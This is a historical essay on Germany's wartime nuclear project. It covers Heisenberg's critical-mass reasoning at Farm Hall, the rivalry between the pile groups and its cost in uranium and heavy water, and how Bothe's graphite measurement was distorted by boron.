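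Nobody had followed up the discovery of element 94. The army's own report from the same month praised the discovery in its introduction and conclusion, but Popp and de Klerk found no references in it to secret papers on the subject. They add that the report's technical chapters still did not recognise that a bomb needs fast neutrons. Heisenberg's lecture was ahead of the report on this point.

Lack of equipment explains part of the neglect. Before reactors existed, only a cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles in a spiral, could produce enough plutonium to study. Fourteen cyclotrons were running worldwide in 1939, nine of them in the United States. By the end of March 1941, Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley had used one to make 0.3 micrograms of plutonium, and by late May it had shown that slow neutrons split plutonium more readily than uranium-235. Germany had only a very small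 cyclotron at Bonn until Bothe finished his in Heidelberg in 1944. Hahn could make only trillionths of a gram of plutonium, and because its half-life is 24,000 years, such a small amount gave off too little radiation for him to detect.

The project could have used cyclotrons in occupied Paris and Copenhagen for this purpose, but did not. It also did not need a cyclotron to estimate how powerful a pile would have to be, or how much plutonium a bomb might contain. Houtermans had shown that a physicist could make progress on paper. Even basic knowledge of plutonium, element 94, had not spread far. Popp and de Klerk note that in the Farm Hall discussions after Hiroshima, only Heisenberg, von Weizsäcker and Diebner spoke of element 94, while Hahn and many of the others were still talking about element 93.

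### The calculation at Farm Hall

On the evening of 6 August 1945, the prisoners at Farm Hall heard that an atomic bomb had destroyed Hiroshima. Heisenberg did not believe it at first. He said the Americans could not possibly have ten tons of pure uranium-235. Hahn asked Heisenberg why he used to say that 50 kg was enough but now said two tons were needed. Heisenberg replied that he would rather not commit himself.

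A fuller BBC report at nine o'clock removed the doubt, and later that night Hahn asked Heisenberg in private how the bomb worked. Bernstein and Cassidy reprint the conversation in *Bomb Apologetics*. Heisenberg explained correctly that the bomb would work only with fast neutrons. When Hahn asked how much material it needed, Heisenberg said that "quite honestly I have never worked it out", because he had never believed that anyone could obtain pure uranium-235.

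Heisenberg then tried to calculate the size of a bomb. Splitting 10²⁴ nuclei takes 80 doublings, and he assumed that a neutron travels about 6 cm between fissions. A particle that takes 80 steps in random directions ends up, on average, about √80 steps from where it started. Six centimetres times √80 is 54 cm, which Heisenberg took as the radius of the bomb. He put its weight at about a ton, but a sphere of uranium that size weighs 13 tons, more than any bomber of the war could carry.

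Heisenberg's multiplication error was less serious than the error in his reasoning. He had calculated a sphere so large that a chain of 80 fissions starting at the centre would usually stay inside it. But a bomb can work even if many neutrons escape, as long as those that remain cause more fissions in each generation than in the last. The critical radius is therefore close to the length of one step in the chain. Bernstein and Cassidy say that a radius of 6 cm would give a mass of just one kilogram, but this also seems to be a mistake, because a uranium sphere of that size weighs about 17 kg.

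Heisenberg found the right method within eight days of the Hiroshima bombing. In a lecture to the other prisoners on 14 August, he used the diffusion equation, as American physicists had done at Los Alamos, to find the radius at which fissions exactly replace the neutrons that escape. For a sphere inside a reflecting jacket, he calculated a radius of 6.2 cm, which corresponds to about 19 kg.

### Had he forgotten it, or never done it?

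Walker, in a book of 1995, put Heisenberg's errors on the first night down to "temporary confusion". On this view he had understood the matter during the war and lost his grip on it under the shock of the news. There is some evidence that he had once known better:

| Date | Source of the figure | Critical mass |
|---|---|---|
| March 1940 | Frisch and Peierls | 0.6 kg |
| November 1941 | Heisenberg, as the inventor Manfred von Ardenne recalled | A few kilograms |
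| February 1942 | Anonymous report to the German army | 10 to 100 kg |
| 6 August 1945 | Heisenberg, to Hahn | "About a ton" (13 tons from his own radius) |
| 14 August 1945 | Heisenberg's lecture | About 19 kg, with a reflecting jacket |
| Today | Modern value for a bare sphere | 46 kg |

Heisenberg is also said to have told Field Marshal Erhard Milch in June 1942 that a bomb able to destroy London would be about the size of a pineapple. This account and Ardenne's are weak evidence because both rest on recollections from long after the war. Hahn's remark about 50 kg is much stronger evidence, since he made it spontaneously and had no reason to invent it.

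Several physicists reject Walker's explanation. Bernstein and Cassidy see no convincing evidence that Heisenberg had done the calculation before August 1945. Gottstein (2016) reports in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* that Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, drew a similar conclusion. Bethe reasoned that Heisenberg could not have been working on a weapon if he still believed it would take tons of uranium. Popp and colleagues agree, and count the physicists Logan and Serber among Walker's critics.

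Meyer and Schwarz offer a third explanation, which treats the two conversations of that evening separately. They suggest that before the nine o'clock broadcast Heisenberg did not yet believe in an American atomic bomb, and that he deliberately gave a false figure in case the British were listening, so that he could later use Germany's knowledge to his advantage. After the broadcast, in their view, he used the 80 random steps only as a simple picture for Hahn, who was a chemist. Both suggestions are doubtful. A month earlier Heisenberg had laughed at the idea of microphones in the house, and he gave Hahn the radius of 54 cm just after admitting that he had never worked out the amount. Gottstein prefers a simpler account, in which Heisenberg had once made a rough estimate and then forgotten it. All of these readings call for some caution because, as Wellerstein (2013) notes in *What did the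 Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, the German originals of the recordings are lost and some of the prisoners may have suspected that others were listening.

The army's figure of 10 to 100 kg is the best evidence on Walker's side. The range includes the true value, and Walker attributes it to Heisenberg, as do Meyer and Schwarz. But the report gives no derivation, and its chapter on explosives cites no secret paper. The range is also less precise than it looks, because spheres of 10 and 100 kg have radii of about 5 and 11 cm. Anyone who knew that the critical radius is roughly the distance a neutron travels between fissions, and that this is several centimetres, could have arrived at the range without solving an equation. The figure shows that somebody in the project understood critical mass better than Heisenberg did on the night of Hiroshima, but not that anyone had done the full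 calculation. Heisenberg's own admission to Hahn makes it unlikely that he had.

The same figure was a reasonable estimate of the critical mass, and the army had it in 1942. This undermines a popular story, repeated in the *New York Times* in 2005, that Heisenberg overestimated the mass and so discouraged Germany from building a bomb. The army's estimate was much more accurate than the one in the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, which was too low by a factor of nearly 80. That error may even have helped the British, because one kilogram sounds far easier to produce than fifty, but their work continued after Chadwick saw that the mass must be larger. The memorandum gave him an argument to check, and it came two years before the German estimate.

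### What the dismissals cost

In April 1933 the new Nazi government forced Jewish professors and civil servants from their posts. Göttingen lost the physicists Max Born and James Franck and the mathematician Richard Courant. Erwin Schrödinger left Berlin, though he was not under personal threat. Harteck's chair in Hamburg had belonged to Otto Stern, who had to leave the same year. Those who stayed also came under pressure. In 1937 the SS newspaper attacked Heisenberg as a "white Jew" for teaching relativity and quantum theory. The SS then investigated him for more than eight months, and the Munich professorship he had been promised went to a minor applied physicist.

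Popp and de Klerk argue that the project never demanded more than the scientists who remained in Germany could do. They accept that the dismissals contributed to the thin quality of the Farm Hall discussions, but warn against making too much of this. Heisenberg's lecture of 14 August supports their view, as does the fear among the émigrés, who knew their former colleagues well. Eugene Wigner, a Hungarian-born physicist in the American programme, warned that Germany might have six plutonium bombs before the end of 1942.

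The loss of critics may have mattered more. In June 1939 Siegfried Flügge, a physicist at Hahn's institute, published an influential article claiming, wrongly, that a chain reaction in natural uranium could explode like a volcano. Popp and de Klerk report that only Meitner, who had worked at the same institute until 1938 but was by then in Sweden, noticed how badly flawed the article was. When Heisenberg made his mistake about resonance a few months later, Müller checked the conclusion and confirmed it. Emigration was not the only reason such mistakes went uncorrected, because the army also restricted what the German groups could tell one another. But nobody made for Germany the calculation that Frisch and Peierls, who were in Birmingham because of the emigration, made for Britain.

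## How was the work divided, and what did the division cost?

When the army took over the uranium work in 1939, it could have put everything under one authority. According to Reed, Erich Schumann, head of the army's research department, wanted to centralise the project at the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics. Instead, the takeover left Germany with two rival groups building piles, and no later official merged them.

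### Who was in charge

The rivalry began before the war. In the spring of 1939, while Esau was collecting uranium for the Research Council, Schumann's staff were already gathering publications on fission without Esau's knowledge. On 15 June the army set up a nuclear section headed by Diebner.

The project's first reorganisation removed most of the people who had started it. Esau's effort had centred on the physicists at Göttingen. According to Popp and de Klerk, the army drafted them shortly before the war and took their materials and equipment. One of them, Wilhelm Hanle, later reported on the boron impurities that can spoil graphite as a moderator. The army also ordered the Reich Bureau of Standards, which Esau ran, to stop its uranium research and hand over its oxide. Esau was not invited to the September meeting.

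The physics institute was harder for the army to take. After five months of negotiation, it got half of the institute in January 1940, and the Kaiser Wilhelm Society kept the rest. The director, the Dutch physicist Peter Debye, refused to become a German citizen and left for America. His staff wanted Heisenberg to succeed him but got Diebner, whom they considered a mediocre scientist. Wirtz said, "We have Nazis in the institute." As a compromise, Heisenberg became an adviser and travelled up from Leipzig once a week. In practice, Diebner handled the administration and Heisenberg set the direction of the research. Park and colleagues trace the problem to Diebner's background, since he had been only a government consultant before the war and lacked the academic standing to bring other physicists and their institutes under his authority.

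In 1942 the army gave the institute back and Heisenberg became its director. Diebner moved to the army's test site at Gottow and carried on with piles of his own. After that it is hard to say who ran the project:

- Late in 1942 Hermann Göring, the new president of the Research Council, put Esau back in charge of nuclear physics. Diebner became Esau's deputy and did most of the coordinating, although he led one of the two groups that needed it.
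- In February 1943 Albert Vögler, president of the Kaiser Wilhelm Society and a favourite of Speer, told Esau that he would personally apportion the research between Berlin and Gottow.
- A month later the army pulled out altogether, and the Research Council began to pay for Diebner's group.
- In October 1943 political pressure on Esau came to a head. Reed thinks Speer was probably behind it. The Research Council approached Gerlach, who accepted on condition that he had absolute authority over the distribution of funds.

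From 1 January 1944, Gerlach had the power to merge the two groups, but he let them continue separately until very near the end of the war.

### How many institutes?

Popp and de Klerk count fewer than 100 workers in 22 institutes in 12 cities, an average of fewer than five per institute. Park lists only nine separate programmes, three of them on reactors. *Tracking the journey of a uranium cube* (Koeth and Hiebert, 2019) describes just three groups, in Berlin, Gottow and Leipzig.

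These authors count different things. The figure of 22 includes every institute with people on the project, even those that only measured nuclear properties. The nine are the larger programmes, each under a director who chose his own research. Koeth and Hiebert's three are the places that ran a numbered series of piles. The lower counts leave out the small contributors, so they aren't evidence that the work was more concentrated than Popp and de Klerk say.

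Much of this dispersal probably did little harm. Popp and de Klerk report that about three-quarters of the work was basic science, meaning developing measuring techniques and collecting nuclear data. A group in Vienna could measure how uranium scatters neutrons without holding up anyone in Heidelberg. German groups also studied six enrichment methods in parallel, which was reasonable when nobody knew which would work. Any harm from dividing the work should show up in the effort to build a pile, which needed tonnes of scarce material in one place.

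### Harteck's dry-ice pile

The earliest case is Harteck's experiment in Hamburg in May and June 1940. He had first imagined a pile with alternating layers of uranium and heavy water, but there was not enough heavy water. He thought of using dry ice, frozen carbon dioxide, as the moderator instead. Carbon and oxygen absorb few neutrons, and the chemical combine I. G. Farben made dry ice on an industrial scale as a refrigerant. Harteck had good contacts in the industry and borrowed 15 tonnes. It was practically free, but it would start to evaporate as soon as it arrived.

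Harteck urged Diebner and Heisenberg to lend him all the uranium they had. They were reluctant, and he received 185 kg of oxide by Popp and de Klerk's account, or about 200 kg by Reed's. He put it into shafts drilled in a block of dry ice about 1.8 metres square and 2.1 metres high. The block had no refrigeration and did not last long. He measured how far neutrons spread through the ice and how strongly the uranium absorbed them. He found no multiplication of neutrons, and with so little uranium he had no hope of a chain reaction.

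Popp and de Klerk cite a recent calculation that 12 to 15 tonnes of oxide would have been enough for a self-sustaining pile, or up to 20 tonnes in a less favourable arrangement. Harteck had between 1 and 1.5 per cent of that. Popp and de Klerk conclude that Germany could have achieved a chain reaction early, quickly and at almost no cost.

That seems too optimistic, because the oxide was probably not available to lend in the spring of 1940. Popp and de Klerk themselves put German uranium production at around ten tonnes a year, and the pile that Heisenberg and Wirtz filled in Berlin the following winter held 6.8 tonnes. Germany could reach the much larger Belgian stocks only once it invaded Belgium in May.

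The estimate is also surprising. Fermi's first working pile took about 42 tonnes of uranium and uranium oxide and 350 tonnes of graphite, and dry ice contains fewer nuclei per cubic metre to slow neutrons than graphite does. Popp and de Klerk point to the cold, because a colder moderator slows neutrons further, and slower neutrons split uranium-235 more readily. But uranium-238 and the moderator also capture slower neutrons more readily, in roughly the same proportion. The cold helps mainly by shortening the distance neutrons travel before they are absorbed, so fewer escape. Popp and de Klerk do not give the arrangement or quantity of dry ice behind the figure, so it is difficult to judge.

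It is easier to accept the more modest claim that, with a few tonnes of oxide instead of a few sacks, Harteck could have tested carbon as a moderator on a useful scale months before the project gave up on graphite. Wirtz wrote after the war that Harteck would most probably have demonstrated neutron multiplication, and that this would have changed the course of the whole project. He found it hard to understand why Harteck had not received the uranium.

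Heisenberg recalled that he had opposed a "big experiment" with "twenty tons of dirty uranium oxide", and that he disliked the idea of Harteck doing the whole project at once. Wirtz also considered it possible that Diebner wanted to keep such experiments in his own field. Popp and de Klerk reject Wirtz's suggestion. They argue that a civil servant of Diebner's rank answered to a strict hierarchy and would have risked dismissal or a charge of sabotage if he had blocked a breakthrough out of selfishness. That argument is weaker if his superiors paid little attention to the project, and by Popp and de Klerk's own account, Schumann called it "atomic nonsense" and the head of the Army Ordnance Office had no special interest in it.

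The more telling failure came two years later, in 1942, when Diebner put 25 tonnes of oxide in paraffin, more than even the highest estimate for a dry-ice pile. Harteck had never believed the verdict against carbon, but by then Diebner had persuaded him to work on enrichment instead, and nobody repeated Harteck's dry-ice experiment with Diebner's oxide. Even if a dry-ice pile had not sustained a chain reaction, it would have been a far better use of the oxide than another paraffin pile.

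### Two stocks of uranium and heavy water

The same problem returned, and was worse, once the project had settled on heavy water, which really was scarce. Deliveries from Norway went to three parallel lines of experiments, then to two after the Leipzig pile burned in June 1942. Diebner had about 590 kg of heavy water in late 1943, and Heisenberg had about 1.5 tonnes the next spring. In 1944 the uranium cubes were also split, with 664 going to Heisenberg and 470 to Diebner. Park (2024) calls relations between the groups "cut-throat competition" over limited resources.

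Wirtz, who built piles with Heisenberg, thought this division had been decisive. He wrote that the project could have built a critical pile if it had combined all its uranium and heavy water. Popp and de Klerk agree, and add that nobody discussed a joint experiment. The army, which had not hesitated to seize materials in 1939, could have ordered one large vessel while it waited for the heavy water and claimed every delivery for that vessel.

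The two stocks came together once, by accident. When Heisenberg's team fled Berlin at the end of January 1945, its uranium and heavy water went first to Stadtilm, where Diebner's group was working. For a few weeks, most of the project's remaining material was in one town. Heisenberg then pressed Gerlach to let his team continue to Haigerloch. Park and colleagues write that the team took most of the uranium and about half the heavy water with it. According to Reed, most of a month passed before work on the pile resumed, at a time when the project had less than three months left.

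### Would pooling have been enough?

Interest in this question has revived since 2013, when a five-pound cube of uranium reached Timothy Koeth at the University of Maryland with a note that it came from "the reactor that Hitler tried to build". Koeth and Hiebert examined its gamma rays and found natural uranium but no caesium-137, a common product of fission, so the cube had never been part of a working reactor. While looking for the history of the other Haigerloch cubes, Koeth opened a box in the US National Archives labelled "German Uranium". It held hundreds of declassified documents about a different set of some 400 cubes, which had belonged to Diebner's group and later entered a black market in Eastern Europe.

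Koeth and Hiebert concluded that the combined stock would have been "more than enough" to make the Haigerloch pile critical. They relied on the earlier Italian computer model and on an estimate that the design might have worked with 50 per cent more cubes. The claim spread through the press, though Silicon Republic's *Researchers reveal how close the Nazis came to building a nuclear reactor* mentioned that the pile would have needed more heavy water as well.

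That qualification turned out to be the main point. Wiesenmüller, Huaccho Zavala and colleagues (2025), in *Serpent 2 simulations of the historic Haigerloch B8 nuclear reactor of 1945*, rebuilt the pile in a modern reactor code, partly from measurements of the replica in the Haigerloch museum, and got a k of 0.952. They then added rings of cubes and widened the tank to match. Their results fit well with the calculations by Park and his colleagues:

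| Pile | Cubes | Calculated k | Could the two groups together have built it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haigerloch pile as built | 664 | 0.938 (Park and colleagues) or 0.952 (Wiesenmüller and colleagues) | Heisenberg's group did |
| Both groups' cubes, best arrangement, 1,500 litres of heavy water | 1,134 | 0.968 (Park) | Yes |
| One extra ring, wider tank | 936 | 0.979 (Wiesenmüller and colleagues) | Enough cubes, heavy water doubtful |
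| Two extra rings, wider tank | 1,344 | 0.998 (Wiesenmüller and colleagues) | No, too little heavy water |
| Critical pile with 3,390 litres of heavy water | 1,500 | 1 (Park and colleagues) | No, too little heavy water |

Wiesenmüller and colleagues estimate that a critical pile needed almost two and a half times the heavy water then available, but that there was enough uranium. It is uncertain how much heavy water Diebner still had in 1945, and if Heisenberg's team really left half of it behind, the total was well above the 1,500 litres that Park assumed. But Park and colleagues put all the heavy water that Germany ever had for its reactor experiments at the equivalent of 2,643 litres of the Haigerloch quality, or 78 per cent of what their critical pile required. The project would therefore have been short even if no heavy water had been lost or diverted.

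So Wirtz was probably wrong, at least about a pile of this type. The idea that a joint experiment would have worked with the heavy water delivered by mid-1942, which was only part of the total, is probably wrong too. But a pooled project might have built a better pile. Wiesenmüller and colleagues found that k kept rising as they thickened the graphite reflector from 40 cm towards 70 cm, and Germany had plenty of graphite. Changing the shape of the fuel would not have helped. When they replaced the chains of cubes with rods containing the same amount of uranium, k fell slightly, to 0.942.

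The surviving cubes also suggest that the groups were less separate by the end than the story of their rivalry implies. The chemists who analysed a Haigerloch cube in 2015 dated its metal to the second half of 1943, when Diebner was running his cube experiments. Wiesenmüller and colleagues report that many of the cubes at Haigerloch were left over from Gottow. Heisenberg's last pile therefore used Diebner's geometry and a good part of Diebner's metal. Here the division mainly caused delay, as Heisenberg's group went on testing plates for about a year and a half after Diebner's first good result with cubes.

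### Secrecy and mistrust

A good result took a long time to reach Berlin from nearby Gottow. Personal rivalry is one reason, but the army had also made it difficult for groups to learn from each other. Early in 1940 it ordered the scientists to keep their results secret even from other members of the Uranium Club, and reserved the right to decide which reports to share. Authors sent in ten copies of each report, typed with carbon paper, and had to draw the graphs and formulas into every copy by hand. Ten copies were not enough for every institute to receive one, even if the army had wanted to circulate everything.

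Some important results had less effect than they should have. When the Leipzig pile showed a neutron surplus in 1942, the obvious next step was to bring the material together. Wirtz was later surprised that nobody in Germany had made the importance of the result known.

The project also neglected element 94, except in Vienna, where the physicist Josef Schintlmeister believed he had found it in nature, in a substance that emitted alpha particles with a range of 1.8 cm. He expected slow neutrons to split the element, and in February 1942 he urged the project to pursue it intensively. The army's report that month did not cite his papers. Secrecy alone cannot explain the omission, since Schintlmeister presented his results at the project's conference in Berlin.

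Politics made people more cautious still. Schumann, Diebner and Erich Bagge, a former student of Heisenberg's, were members or followers of the Nazi party, while Hahn, Harteck, Heisenberg, Gerlach and Wirtz were not. This political split roughly matched the division between the two pile groups, and Wirtz recalled that there was no atmosphere of confidence among the participants. Scientists who lived far from Berlin hesitated to speak up because they did not know the official line. The project also kept them and their closest colleagues out of the army and gave them better working conditions than they had had for twenty years. Popp and de Klerk suggest that most of them preferred not to endanger this by criticising anyone.

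Nobody corrected Heisenberg's belief that a pile would regulate its own temperature, though the error could have killed the people running an experiment if it had succeeded. Deference may have mattered more than secrecy in this case, because plenty of physicists knew of his prediction. Popp and de Klerk attribute the failure to correct him to his enormous reputation and his lack of interest in going back over the theory.

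They overstate the separation, though, when they write that the groups had no interaction. By their own account, the army sometimes bound secret reports into booklets for the other institutes, Bothe advised on Heisenberg's experiments, and cooperation between Heisenberg and Diebner improved after the summer of 1942. But nobody brought together the groups working on the same problem to compare results and abandon the weaker approach.

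### When rival groups help

A single group would not necessarily have served Germany better, and Diebner's cubes are the best evidence for this. Heisenberg preferred plates and had the prestige to impose that preference. In a unified project under his direction, cubes, the better geometry, might have waited even longer for a test. They were tested because Diebner, though less distinguished, had his own laboratory, his own uranium and no obligation to follow Heisenberg's advice. Rival groups can also check each other's errors if they see each other's work.

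The American programme also pursued rival methods for enriching uranium and building piles. It could do so because each method received enough material to succeed or fail on its merits. The German groups shared one small stock, so material given to one group was unavailable to the others.

How much the division mattered depended on the experiment. A few hundred kilograms of uranium are enough to compare two shapes, and two groups can do it faster than one, so in 1943 it made sense for Diebner to hang cubes in heavy water while Heisenberg's group prepared its plates. But a self-sustaining chain reaction requires a minimum amount of material in a single pile, and if two piles each have half the necessary heavy water, neither will work. The sensible course was to let the groups compete on small piles until one design was clearly ahead, then put everything into that design. Diebner's results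 at the end of 1943 were a good reason to make that change, but Gerlach, who took office a few weeks later with control of the money, kept both groups going.

The calculations suggest that he still would not have had enough heavy water for a chain reaction. The American heavy-water pile of 1944, one of several parallel efforts, held more than twice as much as the German reactor experiments received in the entire war.

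## Did a wrong graphite measurement decide the outcome?

The German piles would not have needed heavy water if they had used graphite, as Fermi's did. Graphite was an ordinary industrial product, and Germany had one of the world's leading manufacturers, Siemens Plania. The usual explanation for why the project did without it is that in January 1941 Walther Bothe measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons and got a figure that was much too high. On this account, the army then gave up graphite and committed the project to heavy water, which came from a single plant in Norway. Reed gives this explanation in his survey of wartime piles. Reed (2020), in *Walther Bothe's Graphite*, went further and judged that the decision set the German programme back irreparably.

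Heisenberg did much to spread the story, and his version became more definite over time. In 1947 he left open whether the cause was impurities in the graphite or a fault in the theory. Twenty years later he told an interviewer that Bothe's experiment "was not correct" because Bothe had left air between his pieces of graphite, and the nitrogen in air absorbs neutrons. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2025) tested this account in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* by translating the main German reports on graphite and recalculating the results with modern data.

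### Hopes for carbon in 1940

Physicists express how readily a nucleus captures a neutron as a capture cross section, an imaginary target area measured in barns. One barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres. A moderator's capture cross section has to be only a few millibarns, or thousandths of a barn.

In December 1939 Heisenberg used a theoretical estimate of 3 millibarns for carbon's neutron absorption cross-section, and warned that such values could be wrong by 50 per cent or more. Two months later, after Bothe had pointed out an error in Heisenberg's first report, Heisenberg doubted that even pure carbon would be good enough, though he thought that arranging the uranium in layers might help. Karl-Heinz Höcker did the calculations for a layered pile in April 1940. He found that a carbon pile would gain only about a tenth as many neutrons as a heavy-water pile if the cross-section was 3 millibarns,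 and none if it was 7.8. The theorists had doubts about carbon nine months before Bothe's graphite measurement.

The other worry was boron, a common impurity. One boron atom captures about as many slow neutrons as 200,000 carbon atoms. In March 1940 Georg Joos, at Göttingen, told the army that carbon was the most promising route to a chain reaction, but that it could contain only about one boron atom per million. His colleague Wilhelm Hanle vaporised samples in an electric arc and looked for boron in the light they gave off. He found about a hundred boron atoms per million in commercial graphite and about ten in charcoal. A 300-amp current did not drive the boron out of the graphite, because the boron had formed a carbide that hardly evaporates.

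Only carbon made from sugar or starch passed the test. Joos proposed that a chemical firm produce a few kilograms for nuclear experiments. But sugar carbon was a foam that he could compact to only about 60 per cent of the density of good graphite.

Bothe knew of this work when he made his first attempt. In June 1940 he reported on a 70 cm cube of rather impure graphite with a neutron source inside. Hermann Schüler, a spectroscopist in Berlin, had found calcium, titanium, vanadium and magnesium in the graphite, but no boron. Bothe concluded that pure carbon might capture even fewer neutrons than Heisenberg had assumed. He urged the project to build a pile of uranium oxide and carbon immediately.

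### The sphere in Heidelberg

For a better measurement Bothe and his colleague Peter Jensen obtained electrographite from Siemens Plania. They thought it was probably the purest carbon that anyone made in large quantities. Their aim was to find the diffusion length, which measures how far slow neutrons spread through a material before it absorbs them. They proceeded as follows:

1. They stacked closely fitting blocks into a sphere 110 cm across, which must have weighed more than a tonne. They wrapped it in rubber and lowered it into a tank of water.
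2. At the centre they put a neutron source made of radon and beryllium. Some of its neutrons slowed down in the graphite. Others escaped, slowed down in the water and drifted back in.
3. They placed small detectors 6 cm and 50 cm from the centre and left them overnight. The detectors held dysprosium, a metal that becomes radioactive when it captures slow neutrons, so their radioactivity the next day showed how many slow neutrons had been at each point.
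4. They repeated the measurement with a layer of cadmium around the graphite, which stopped slow neutrons from drifting back in. Subtracting this count from the first left only the neutrons that had entered from the water.
5. Without any absorption, these neutrons would have been equally dense everywhere in the sphere. In fact there were 1.36 times as many at 50 cm as at 6 cm, because the graphite captured some of them on their way to the centre.

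Bothe and Jensen calculated a diffusion length of 36 ± 2 cm from this ratio. Heisenberg's estimate for carbon implied 61 cm.

The next step was to turn the length into a capture cross section. A slow neutron moves in short steps, bouncing from nucleus to nucleus until one of them captures it. How far it gets depends on both the scattering that sets the length of each step and the capture that ends the walk. The formula is

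capture = 1 / (3 × N² × scattering × L²)

where N is the number of atoms per cubic centimetre and L is the diffusion length. For the Siemens graphite, N was about 8.4 × 10²², and N² about 7.0 × 10⁴⁵. Bothe and Jensen took the scattering cross section to be 4 barns, or 4 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres. With L at 36 cm, the bottom of the fraction comes to about 1.09 × 10²⁶, and the capture cross section to 9.2 × 10⁻²⁷ square centimetres. That is 9.2 millibarns, three times Heisenberg's estimate and well above Höcker's limit of 7.8.

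Either the carbon itself or an impurity could have captured the extra neutrons. To find out which, Bothe and Jensen burned 3.6 kg of the graphite in a platinum furnace, which turned the carbon into gas and left most minerals behind as ash. They pressed the remaining 3.3 grams into a small disc and measured how many neutrons it absorbed. The disc absorbed 7 per cent of them, compared with the 25 per cent or so expected if the ash had contained everything responsible for the extra absorption.

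That put the impurities at only about 1.7 millibarns and left 7.5 for carbon, with an uncertainty of 1. Bothe and Jensen considered whether something had escaped during the burning, but thought it very unlikely because Siemens had made the graphite in a far hotter furnace than the one they burned it in. They concluded that carbon, even free of mineral impurities, could hardly serve as a moderator unless the uranium was enriched.

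### Two errors, and one that Bothe did not make

One error was the scattering value of 4 barns. Park and colleagues' modern simulation of the experiment gives 4.93. Stronger scattering means that a neutron takes shorter steps and collides more often in spreading the same distance, so each nucleus must capture neutrons less readily. Putting 4.93 into the formula lowers the result from 9.2 to about 7.5 millibarns. The measured ratio of 1.36 also corresponds more closely to a diffusion length of 35.4 cm than to the 36 cm Bothe and Jensen gave. With both corrections, the result is 7.7 millibarns.

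The most avoidable error in Bothe's experiment was the figure of 4 barns, which he had taken from Heisenberg. It was a rounded version of a measurement made at Columbia University in 1935, and physicists at Cambridge had since obtained 4.8. Fermi relied on the same Columbia measurement, so the American capture values were also about 20 per cent too high.

The corrected figure of 7.7 millibarns is just below Höcker's limit of 7.8, but the difference means little because an uncertainty of 2 cm in the diffusion length changes the figure by almost 1 millibarn. Höcker's limit was no more certain, since it depended on rough wartime data and on flat layers of uranium, which waste more neutrons than lumps do. At best, the comparison suggests that a pile of Siemens graphite would have been close to having no gain.

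The larger error came from the ash analysis, because much of the boron had escaped with the smoke. Boron in graphite is mostly boron carbide, a very stable compound. Heat during manufacture breaks up some of this carbide, and single boron atoms become trapped in the growing crystals. When the graphite burns, these atoms combine with oxygen and escape as gas. Chemists did not fully understand this until the 1950s. The capture cross section of pure carbon is about 3.15 millibarns under the conditions of the experiment, very close to Heisenberg's estimate and less than half of what Bothe reported.

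Bothe's measurement was therefore roughly right for the graphite in his laboratory but badly wrong for carbon itself. Park and colleagues emphasise that he was right to find German graphite impractical. This is fair, but his report ruled out carbon of any purity, so anyone who believed it had no reason to look for purer graphite.

The air gaps that Heisenberg blamed can be dismissed. Park and colleagues calculate that one per cent of air would have raised the result to 17.7 millibarns, which Bothe could not have missed. They seem to mean one per cent by weight, far more than a sphere open to the atmosphere could have held. By the same figures, gaps filling one per cent of the sphere's volume would have added less than a hundredth of a millibarn.

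### Hanle finds the boron

In April 1941, three months after Bothe's report, Hanle examined the Siemens graphite and found between two and ten boron atoms per million. He calculated that nine per million would explain the whole difference between Bothe's value for carbon and Heisenberg's. He also suggested that the ash might have absorbed so little because boron had escaped during the burning as boron monoxide, a compound that German chemists had announced only six months earlier.

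He needed almost another year to get a more exact figure. He ran out of boron-free copper for his electrodes and could not get more. After he moved to Giessen, he found that the sugar carbon he used as a clean reference also contained boron, in amounts that varied between samples. He had to test many sugars before he found one, from a firm in the Rhineland, that was practically free of boron. On 17 March 1942 he reported six to eight boron atoms per million in Bothe's graphite, which he noted was about the smallest amount anyone could measure.

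He was right. Park and colleagues simulated graphite with seven boron atoms per million and the trace of cadmium that Hanle had allowed for, and got an absorption cross-section of 7.72 millibarns. Bothe's own data, corrected for scattering, give 7.68. The match is partly luck, given the uncertainties in both figures, but the two methods were independent. Boron absorbed more than half of the neutrons captured in the Siemens graphite.

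This finding should have reopened the question of carbon. Bothe apparently never heard of it directly, which is less surprising given the army's secrecy rules. When he published his experiment in 1944, he conceded that tiny amounts of boron might have escaped the ash. He had also changed the scattering value to 4.5 barns, which lowered his figure for carbon to 6.4 millibarns. Park and colleagues estimate that if he had used the new scattering value in 1941 and known of Hanle's boron, he would have got 5.0 millibarns, close to the 4.9 the Americans were using.

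In its report of February 1942, the army acknowledged that the graphite had contained boron and that carbon's true neutron capture was probably lower than Bothe's figure. It still rejected carbon because, it said, a purer product was practically impossible to make. Hanle's precise measurement came about three weeks later. He mentioned a method from soil analysis that might extract boron from graphite, but added that further work would be worthwhile only if the project was still considering carbon.

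In January 1941 the objection to carbon was that carbon itself absorbed too many neutrons. By 1942 it was that nobody could make carbon pure enough, which was a question for a manufacturer. In September 1947 Erich Höhne, a former works director at Siemens Plania, wrote to Heisenberg that he was surprised to read of the problem, since nobody had raised it with him or his staff. He said the firm could have supplied purer graphite for scientific purposes at any time. Heisenberg answered that this was probably true, and blamed the authorities for not taking enough interest.

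These letters, which Popp and de Klerk cite against the army's reasoning, are weaker evidence than they look, because Höhne's purer graphite might have been hardly any better for a pile. Park and colleagues suggest that he was thinking of a hotter furnace, which Siemens did introduce later in the war. At about 3,000 °C, most metal compounds boil out of graphite, but boron stays. The first process for removing boron, which used chlorine gas, dates from 1947. The letters do show that the project gave up on German industry without consulting it.

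### The same puzzle in New York

American physicists went through much of this at the same time. In July 1939 Leo Szilard began asking companies for their purest graphite. He wrote to Fermi that they should perhaps favour heavy water until they had reliable data on carbon.

In April 1940 Fermi and his colleague Herbert Anderson measured neutron capture in about four tons of commercial graphite and got 3.0 millibarns. This was too low, since the corrected figures put the value for that graphite above 5 millibarns. Park and colleagues attribute the error to the method's assumption that cadmium blocks only the slowest neutrons, when it also blocks some faster ones. A repeat in 1942 gave 4.9. Because 3.0 is near the modern value for pure carbon, some histories credit Fermi with finding the right value that Bothe missed, but Fermi's graphite was not pure. The first American measurement was also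 wrong, but it made graphite look better than it was, which probably helped to keep it in favour.

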